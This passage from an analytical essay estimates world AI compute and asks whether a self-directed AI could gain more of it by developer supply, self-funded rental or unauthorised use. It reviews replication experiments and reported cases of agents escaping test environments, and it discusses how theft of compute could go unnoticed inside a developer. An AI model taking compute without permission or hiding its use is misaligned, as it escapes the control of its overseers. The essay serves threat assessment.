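The critics were therefore right about individual developers but not about the world as a whole. Each developer seems to be taking nearly all the compute it can get. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on this growth. Yet more than half of the world's operating compute was probably being used for something else.

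An AI could have exploited little of the remainder. The gap between 20 million H100e sold and 16 million operating consists of chips in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and an AI can't run on chips without power. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Some chips wait longer. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes allegations that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites were not ready and had no electricity for them.

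Chips that are switched on but underused would be more help. *Surprise! 79 Percent of Companies Use Less Than Half Their GPU Capacity*, from the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), describes surveys that VentureBeat's research arm ran in July, August and September. Of 385 respondents at organisations with at least 100 employees, 79 percent said their AI chips were idle at least half the time. Many companies had bought chips because they feared a shortage, but their staff then preferred to pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the companies can't install on their own machines.

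The survey counted respondents, not chips, so it does not measure how much of the world's compute is idle. If all the chips outside the hyperscalers' 71 percent stood idle half the time, about 15 percent of the world's compute would be unused. That estimate is surely too high for those chips, which include the ones in SpaceX's busy data centres, but it leaves out any idle chips at the hyperscalers. Some companies also hold chips in reserve for busy periods.

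### Chips in other uses

Most of the overhang is chips that someone else is already using. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for its users, used about half of its 1.7 million operating H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. DeepMind used a little under half of Google's 3.4 million. Much of the rest served Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic. Elsewhere, chips ran smaller companies' language models, generated images and video, or were used for biology and robotics.

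These uses have value, though perhaps less than running an advanced AI would. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business with revenue of more than $200 billion a year. Anyone who wanted the chips running those systems would have to offer Meta more than it earns from them, or take the chips without permission. Many other chips are under cloud contracts that typically last about five years.

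Companies can still get large blocks of compute quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its successor for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 equalled nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e. Google's price works out at about $4.50 an hour for each H100e, more than three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on long contracts at the end of 2025. The contracts may differ in other ways, but such a high price would be unlikely if there were a large surplus of idle chips.

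The surplus also depends on what the AI would be doing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI compute, could have produced at the end of 2025 running a large open model. If each request contained 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the chips could have written 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, as when an agent works through a long task, they could have written only 500 million. Estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At the highest estimate, the chips could have met demand five times over if requests were short, but only an eighth of it if they were long.

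Demand also appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in 18 months. The estimates of demand are crude, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are. But an AI that needed each copy to work for long stretches would find much less spare computing power than you would expect from the number of chips.

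### How large a jump the existing chips allow

If OpenAI had taken over every operating AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, its compute would have risen about ninefold, from 1.74 million to 16 million H100e. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate ninefold growth takes log(9.2)/log(4) = 1.6 years, or 19 months. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with AI completing tasks four to six times as long. That gain in ability would be a large advance if it came overnight, but the company was already on course to reach the same amount of compute by the summer of 2027.

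The ninefold figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would have left nobody else with any AI chips. If all five developers had instead pooled their chips and taken over the rest of the world's, their combined compute would have grown only 2.6-fold, or about eight months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

Better software could produce a jump of similar size with no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility. A tenfold gain in efficiency would have made OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e equivalent to 17.4 million, more than the world's entire operating stock. Chips that are fully occupied today could then become an overhang.

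An AI that starts small could make a far larger jump. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which are one generation newer than the H100, has the computing power of about 180 H100s.

| Starting compute | After gaining 100,000 H100e | After gaining every operating chip |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.06 times as much | 9 times |
| A cluster of 10,000 H100e | 11 times | 1,600 times |
| One rack of 72 chips | 550 times | 88,000 times |

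A stolen or openly released model could be capable even if it started on very little hardware, and it could gain a great deal from each new data centre. The weights of Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable open model in May 2026, take up about 500 gigabytes, and a single GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. One rack could generate about 400,000 tokens a second on short requests.

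However, growing 550-fold would not put such an AI ahead of the developers. With 100,000 H100e, it would have about 6 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less than 2 percent a year later if OpenAI's compute tripled. It could run many more copies of itself, but the developers could run even more copies, probably of a better model. To overtake them, it would need much better software or a large part of the world's chips. Bostrom's argument fits a small project with a breakthrough that no one else has. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* called this the "9 men in a basement" case. A well-funded project would have bought most of its hardware before the breakthrough.

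### The claim that racing ahead avoids an overhang

Some people worried about AI have argued for this reason that developers should advance as fast as possible. They reason that if the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly set thousands of them running, and society has time to adapt. Sandberg's post contains an early form of the idea, suggesting that if a late and abrupt arrival looked likely, one response would be to remove the software obstacles sooner, though he presumed this would be very hard. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 to justify the company's speed.

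The arithmetic alone supports the idea that spare computing power could build up. If software did not improve for two years while the stock of chips tripled each year, the next breakthrough would have nine times as many chips to run on.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their site that intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might discover algorithms or chip designs that soon let a thousand better systems run on the same hardware. There is room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter systems would teach people how to make them safe, which they regard as the unsolved problem. They add that Altman undermined his own argument by rushing to build far more computing hardware.

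The threshold is a conjecture, which the site bases on how quickly humans outpaced other animals. The point about hardware has more evidence behind it and applies to the whole industry. People buy chips largely because AI is advancing, whereas the arithmetic above assumes they would buy them at the same rate even if it weren't. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that this amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Racing ahead with AI thus helped create the large stock of chips that any later breakthrough could use.

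### A shrinking margin

Fast growth at the leading developers does reduce the overhang in one respect, because the chips they take over are no longer available from other uses. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies hold 20 percent of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

so it doubles in log(2)/log(4/3) = 2.4 years, or about two and a half, and reaches 80 percent within five. Epoch AI warns that the remaining chips are not free for the taking. The companies would have to outbid other users, wait for contracts to end or secure most of the new supply.

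More recent figures suggest that this could happen sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together held about 18 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, less than the threefold growth in the example. If the two companies' compute kept growing fourfold a year, their share would double in about 1.6 years and pass half in the first half of 2028. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects much the same. According to Wallstreetcn's *By 2028, Most of the World's AI Compute Will Belong to Just Two Companies*, he reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

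With a 20 percent share, the two companies could in principle grow to five times their size by taking over everyone else's chips. At 80 percent, they could grow by only a quarter this way, and any further growth would have to come from new production. For an AI that starts on a single rack, the stock of chips it could expand into grows every year, but the two companies use a growing share of that stock and have good reason to notice if any of it goes missing.

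## Gaining control of existing computing power

An AI might be given computing power by its developer, pay for it, or take it without permission, but the evidence for these three routes is very uneven. Developers already supply chips on an enormous scale. The idea that an AI could pay for its own computing power rests mostly on arithmetic, and what researchers know about unauthorised use comes from a handful of experiments in artificial settings.

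### Chips that a developer supplies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how quickly a company with a good product can acquire compute. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was by then approaching $45 billion. Much of the new demand across the industry was for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks. In April Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. The deal to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 followed in May, at up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, but less than the $21 billion by which its annualised revenue grew in the first quarter.

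Managers at Anthropic rented this hardware with customers' and investors' money, without Claude having to seek it. OpenAI is growing in the same way. According to testimony from Greg Brockman, its president, OpenAI's bill for computing power in 2026 would come to $50 billion, triple the figure for 2025.

In a July 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, while the leading developers' computing power was growing threefold. He estimated that Anthropic's margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model, was 40 percent in 2025 and probably over 80 percent in 2026 for its Fable model. Each dollar spent on running a model brings in $1.67 at a 40 percent margin and $5 at an 80 percent margin, although he cautioned that the most recently rented chips may earn less than that.

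Spending on compute rose within months of revenue. Anthropic's was reportedly due to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and by the third it was close to $10 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of the increase is due to higher rents, and the capacity in the April contracts arrives over several years. Even so, a developer with a popular model can add hundreds of thousands of H100e in less than a year, far more than by any other route.

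Chips supplied in this way stay under other people's control. Anthropic rents almost all of the chips it uses, so either Anthropic or the chips' owners could switch them off. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with computing power equivalent to around 500,000 H100 chips, more than two-fifths of Anthropic's total.

Anthropic's control over its computing power is becoming looser as AI completes more of the company's research with only high-level supervision. An agent that plans and launches experiments already decides what some of its developer's chips do from hour to hour, though it can't keep control of them if the developer objects.

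### Renting chips with earned money

An AI could try to pay for its own chips. Dwarkesh Patel's essay argues that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, that chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current pay for engineers. This was about 15 times the spot price (the price for immediate use without a long contract) in July, which implies a spot price of about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour.

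At that price, renting 10,000 H100e would cost $167 million a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion, or 15 times as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the price in completed rentals was $2.74 an hour by mid-October, which would raise the rental cost to $240 million a year and lower the ratio to about 10.

While the gap between earnings and rent lasted, such an AI could grow very quickly. Suppose it starts with one chip, collects its pay every month and spends everything on the next month's rent. Each month the number of chips is then multiplied by

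monthly income per chip / monthly rent per chip

At October's rent of $2,000 a month, the $20,800 a chip earns each month would pay for just over 10 chips, and the AI would have 10,000 chips in about four months. If rents rose to half of each chip's income, the number of chips would only double each month, and the same growth would take 13 months. If rents rose to $250,000 a year, they would use up all of that income and the number of chips would not grow.

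The four-month figure assumes that new customers appear as fast as new chips and that owners accept rent one month at a time, which most don't. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the market uses contracts of six months or longer, and some buyers now agree to pay more than 20 percent in advance. If owners demanded a year's rent in advance, a month's income from one chip would pay for only 0.87 of another, and reaching 10,000 chips would take about 15 months.

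A chip also brings in far less today than the engineer's salary in the example. Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue comes to about $25,000 for each of the 1.19 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025, which is a tenth of $250,000 and hardly more than a year's rent at October's price. If only half the chips were serving customers, each of those brought in about $50,000. Both figures are slightly too high, because Anthropic had added chips by the time its revenue reached $30 billion. An AI that earned as much per chip as one of the world's most successful developers could therefore cover its rent, but would grow much more slowly than in the example.

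Competition would narrow the gap further. If one AI could earn ten times its rent, other companies with similar models could do the same, and their bids for the same chips would raise rents. Dwarkesh Patel also expects much higher rents, based on developers' accounts. For revenue to grow tenfold while compute grows threefold, margins must rise, compute must become more expensive, or developers must devote a larger share of their chips to customers. Developers resist giving customers a larger share because they want the chips for training. If only margins changed, they would have to reach the mid-90s percent by the end of 2027, which Patel finds hard to believe.

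Rents have already risen. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most of the industry had expected newer chips to make the H100 cheaper. On the trading platform Ornn, the hourly price rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 in early September, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to old ones, according to Jeong Seung-pil's *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Older H100 Scarce* (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. These prices fluctuate a lot, and the October figure of $2.74 comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that rents fell in between.

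The largest buyers pay even more. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Google's contract with SpaceX costs roughly twice the spot price for the same chips. He explains that big developers can't rely on the spot market because they need many chips together and somewhere secure for their models and their customers' information. An AI trying to protect its own weights would have similar needs.

Commenters on Dwarkesh Patel's essay said he had confused value with price. A chip may do $250,000 worth of work, but its rent depends on whether the chip maker, the AI company or the customer keeps the gain. Competition between AI companies might also push down the price of the work. One reader thought the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once coding agents had taken over. Another pointed to Bitcoin mining, where new machines don't increase the total reward, so each machine's income falls until it barely covers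 its costs. That reader accepted that AI has no such automatic limit and that a chip shortage could keep rents high while it lasted.

Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises and innovates. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that millions of AI engineers might have the same effect, but conceded that the increase might be too big and too fast for the comparison to hold. His critics think it would be, because human workers have years to move into new specialities, while a company can copy an AI worker at once.

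Either outcome is bad for an AI that hopes to finance its own growth, because the profit on each chip shrinks. In Dwarkesh Patel's version, rents rise towards what a chip can earn, while in his critics' version, earnings fall towards the rent. At October's rent and an income of $50,000 per chip, the AI in the example would need more than a year to reach 10,000 chips, even on monthly contracts.

The exception would be an AI that was clearly better than anything its competitors could run on the same hardware. High chip rents favor the best model because they make wasted chip time more expensive. If a weaker model needs two hours on a chip for a job that the best one finishes in one, choosing the best model saves $2 when chips cost $2 an hour and $20 when they cost $20 an hour. An AI with such a lead could outbid everyone else and still make a profit. But a model that good would most likely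 belong to a leading developer, which would collect the income itself, and a stolen copy would have to compete with the original.

### Use without permission

An AI that ran on other people's chips without permission would not have to pay for them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of human control. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole of the ability in question, and produced results that would carry over to the real world.

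Autonomous replication, an AI's ability to make working copies of itself without human help, matters most here. Only two of the 19 studies in the review tested it. One gives weak evidence that AI systems have this ability and the other gives weak evidence that they don't, so the review rates the evidence as "speculative", its lowest grade. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, so none showed an AI completing the whole sequence of getting hold of chips, copying itself onto them and keeping the copies running under realistic conditions.

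These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that an AI could do it. The review covers systems available up to the middle of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Uuk and colleagues add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible to run, so laboratory evidence may stay weak even if the abilities are real. However, they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still judged loss of control as a whole only "weakly plausible".

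Another experiment shows how much the available tests leave out. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five tasks, ranging from copying a file to placing a copy of a program on a neighbouring test machine. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Each test machine had about 2 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the weights of a model like Kimi K2.6, so the models were copying small programs rather than themselves. Raizada and colleagues consider the ability to acquire money and compute central to the more lasting forms of replication, but they did not test it because buying things is hard to simulate.

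*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes software that rents its own servers without using advanced AI. Each copy runs on a rented server, distributes freely licensed videos and holds some Bitcoin. Every 12 hours it either extends its lease, rents another server and installs a new copy there, or does nothing. A copy that is about to run out of money sends what remains to a better-funded one. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the group grew to 33 servers before running out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days.

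Simple rules are therefore enough to manage leases and payments, as long as each server's income exceeds its rent. The experiment is less informative about whether an AI could earn that income, because the simulation supplied it. It also used ordinary servers, which cost far less than a machine that can run a leading model.

### Barriers to getting a few servers

Most of the barriers depend heavily on how many chips an AI is trying to get. The table compares one server, a cluster of the size used in earlier examples, and a stock close to that of a leading developer. It uses October's rental price and 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, based on the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI needed for about 1.7 million H100e.

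| | One server with eight H100s | 10,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a year | $192,000 | $240 million | $24 billion |
| Electric power | 9 kilowatts | 11 megawatts | 1.1 gigawatts |
| Share of all compute sold by the end of 2025 | 0.00004% | 0.05% | 5% |

Anyone with an ordinary business account can rent computing power on the scale shown in the first column. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises chips by the hour, with no contract, set up in about 90 seconds, and an interface that lets customers' own software place orders. At October's prices, eight H100s rent for about $16,000 a month, which would not look unusual in a small company's accounts.

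Memory and fast links between chips set a minimum size for the hardware that can run a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would fill at least seven, and in practice a copy would need a whole eight-chip server. The chips must also exchange data constantly. GMI Cloud's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs* warns that with slower connections this kind of work runs into severe bottlenecks beyond two to four chips. GMI Cloud has a commercial interest, since it rents out both the slower and the faster kind, but SemiAnalysis likewise reports that many large models run best on tightly linked systems such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks. An AI that got into thousands of office computers with one chip each could run small models on them, but it couldn't combine them into one large machine.

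Shortages can stop small buyers as well as large ones. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Most said that no such chips were coming off contract, and short-term rentals had sold out for every type of chip. The shortage may have eased by October, when EconoTimes counted 34 providers advertising H100s on demand, at a median of $3.53 an hour. Scarcity might make an AI wait or pay more for a server, but it can't be relied on to stop the AI from getting one.

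Unauthorised use is also hardest to notice when it is small. Nine kilowatts is less than 0.02% of the power drawn by a 50-megawatt data centre, and many companies in the VentureBeat survey left their chips idle much of the time. The barriers to getting a few servers are therefore weak, apart from the need for properly linked chips. A few servers could keep a stolen model running, which would be a serious problem, but they would add very little to its capability.

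### Barriers to getting thousands of chips

Concentrated ownership becomes a barrier only when an AI needs a large part of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers increased their share of that compute from 63 percent at the start of 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100e, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent. The 29 percent outside the five companies still comes to nearly 6 million H100e, so an AI that needed 10,000 would need less than 0.2 percent of it. An AI that wanted millions of H100e would have to make a deal with at least one of the five or break through its security. Concentration also creates a risk, since a serious breach at one hyperscaler would expose more compute than breaches at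 hundreds of smaller companies.

Buying computing power in bulk requires negotiating with people. SemiAnalysis reports that customers negotiate large contracts one at a time, and that these contracts last four or five years and cover blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt block holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cloud companies use the contracts to borrow money for the hardware, so their lenders have a reason to care whether the customer will still be paying in five years. In early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. An AI with enough money could hire people to negotiate for it, but they would need a credible company behind them, and the AI would probably have to wait for capacity.

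Checks on the original customer can miss whoever ends up using the chips. SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants who divide their clusters and sublet the parts. Physical chips also reach people who aren't supposed to have them. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, with considerable uncertainty. People ran that trade, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could do alone, but it shows that a determined buyer can get tens of thousands of chips past official controls.

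Governments have recently begun to require more checks on remote customers. Since 2009, the US Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign company could therefore use chips in an overseas data centre even if shipping those chips to it was illegal. In January 2026, the department began requiring importers of advanced chips in China and Macau to vet their customers, including remote ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

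The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a broader rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

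The rule doesn't cover small customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading its work across them. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would be about 13 times the threshold, but a single 72-chip rack would be well under it.

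The rule is meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals, and it would affect a self-directed AI only by accident. Data centre operators have to check where a customer is based and who controls it, but not whether a person or a program is placing the orders. If an AI acted through an American company, its supplier would not need a licence. Ownership checks might still expose a customer with no real people behind it, especially if the operator applied them to everyone. The rule also formally repealed a 2025 regulation, never enforced, that would have controlled the export of some model weights.

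Bills and electricity use are better evidence of theft on this scale. At October's rent, the owner of 10,000 stolen H100e would lose $20 million a month. The chips would draw 11 megawatts, about as much as 9,000 American homes. When chips are scarce, other customers are usually waiting for them, so an owner would soon look for the missing capacity.

These signs would be much harder to notice inside the AI's own developer. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e, and those chips would draw power and cost money whether they were running an approved experiment or something an agent had added on its own. To tell the two apart, the developer would need records of what each chip was running and why.

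## Making more chips, data centres and electric power

An AI that couldn't get enough existing chips would need new ones. At the latest growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute doubles about every nine months. But the new chips come from factories that companies began planning years ago, and customers have already reserved much of the output. The premise that an AI could get enough new chips is therefore strong over several years but weak over several weeks. For periods in between, it depends on which part of the production chain would have to expand.

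### From a chip design to a working data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A buyer in a hurry can order an existing design, so designing the chip need not cause any delay. A new design helps only after factories have made it in quantity. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

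TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In March 2026 Dylan Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ASML builds about 70 a year and will build about 100 a year by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). If both increases applied to EUV machines, ASML would be building about 118 a year by 2028. Even so, the company now expects demand to exceed supply in both years (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers already want to order machines for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A new buyer without a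 reservation would probably wait until 2029 or later.

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the ultimate limit on AI compute, but that limit is still some way off. He estimates that it takes 3.5 machines to produce a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year. The 70 machines that ASML builds in a year could add 20 gigawatts to annual production if they made only AI chips. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed roughly that much power.

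Chip factories take years to build, but AI companies can get more chips from existing ones by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced production of logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating, in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. In principle, AI companies could have bought about eight times as much without any new factories. This reserve is shrinking, because AI's share of advanced production is growing and the new Rubin chips need one of TSMC's most advanced processes.

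The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. All three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The newsletter longyield reports that buyers must book HBM 12 to 15 months ahead. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. In June Nvidia approved all three companies as suppliers of the newest type of HBM, but early estimates in techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* still put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's Rubin at 60 to 70 percent.

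TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging. This was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. Its packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, so capacity at a bottleneck can nearly double within a year when enough customers are willing to pay. Packaging is still scarce, and longyield reports that customers have booked all of it until at least mid-2027.

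Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Installation then takes a few weeks to three months. So even with spare capacity at every step and an empty data centre ready, new chips would take about five to seven months to go into service.

If no data centre is available, somebody has to build one. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

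Supplying a data centre with electricity may take longer than constructing the building. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the wait for a transformer, which converts electricity from one voltage to another, at more than 160 weeks. According to longyield, permits and queues for grid connections have held up 7 gigawatts of planned US data centres. That is enough power to run more than 6 million H100e at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to compute. The 160-week and 7-gigawatt figures come from small publications and deserve less weight than the chip estimates.

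*AI infrastructure supply and demand* surveys the disclosures of a broader group of 42 companies, from memory makers to electricity suppliers, and also finds shortages: 30 report a limit on supply or capacity. It identifies memory as the main limit now and electricity as the main one from 2027. Dylan Patel is more optimistic about power because at least 16 kinds of supplier can provide generating equipment. A data centre with its own generators doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, so grid delays may make electricity more expensive without stopping construction.

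### What the growth costs

Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold over the latest year. It also sees some evidence that additions of new capacity are slowing further, though this slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster than raw computing capacity, increasing 4.6-fold over the same year by Epoch AI's measure.

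Companies have paid for this growth by sharply increasing capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies, including four in China, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's total. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI alone to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost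 1 percent of world economic output.

The companies can't increase their spending at this rate for long out of current income. Over the past year, the free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. But some current delays have causes other than a shortage of money. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

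Epoch AI identifies a more serious problem a few years ahead, when OpenAI and Anthropic have taken over most of the existing supply of compute. Their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even though each dollar buys more compute than the year before.

If compute per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, roughly the historical rate, annual spending must grow by a factor of

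4 / 1.3 = 3.1

It improved faster than that in 2025, when the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024 while the largest companies spent only about 70 percent more. That suggests each dollar bought about 60 percent more compute, although the comparison is rough. At that rate, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029 and reach almost $16 trillion in 2030, about 14 percent of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

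Progress would continue if spending grew more slowly, because even a constant budget adds chips every year. But from around the end of the decade, an AI that needed its compute to quadruple every year to keep improving might not get it, even if its developer were willing to provide it.

### How a forecast from 2025 has held up

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman. An accompanying paper, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), forecast the world's compute. This table compares that forecast with later estimates, which start from the roughly 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and assume that the latest 2.6-fold annual growth continues.

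| End of year | Forecast in April 2025 (H100e) | Later estimate or projection (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million |

Dean's forecast was slightly too low for 2025 and will probably be far too low for 2026. He expected AI data centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and spending seems to be almost a year ahead of that. He was right that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be the main limits before advanced logic. But he underestimated electricity use, allowing 750 watts for each H100e in 2025, when OpenAI's data centres needed about 1,100.

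In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that compute had grown mostly as its AI 2027 scenario predicted, except perhaps in the largest training runs. Its best guess was that nobody had yet trained a model with much more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Across everything it measured, progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In that first year, then, the supply of compute kept closer to the scenario than some of the results that were supposed to follow from it.

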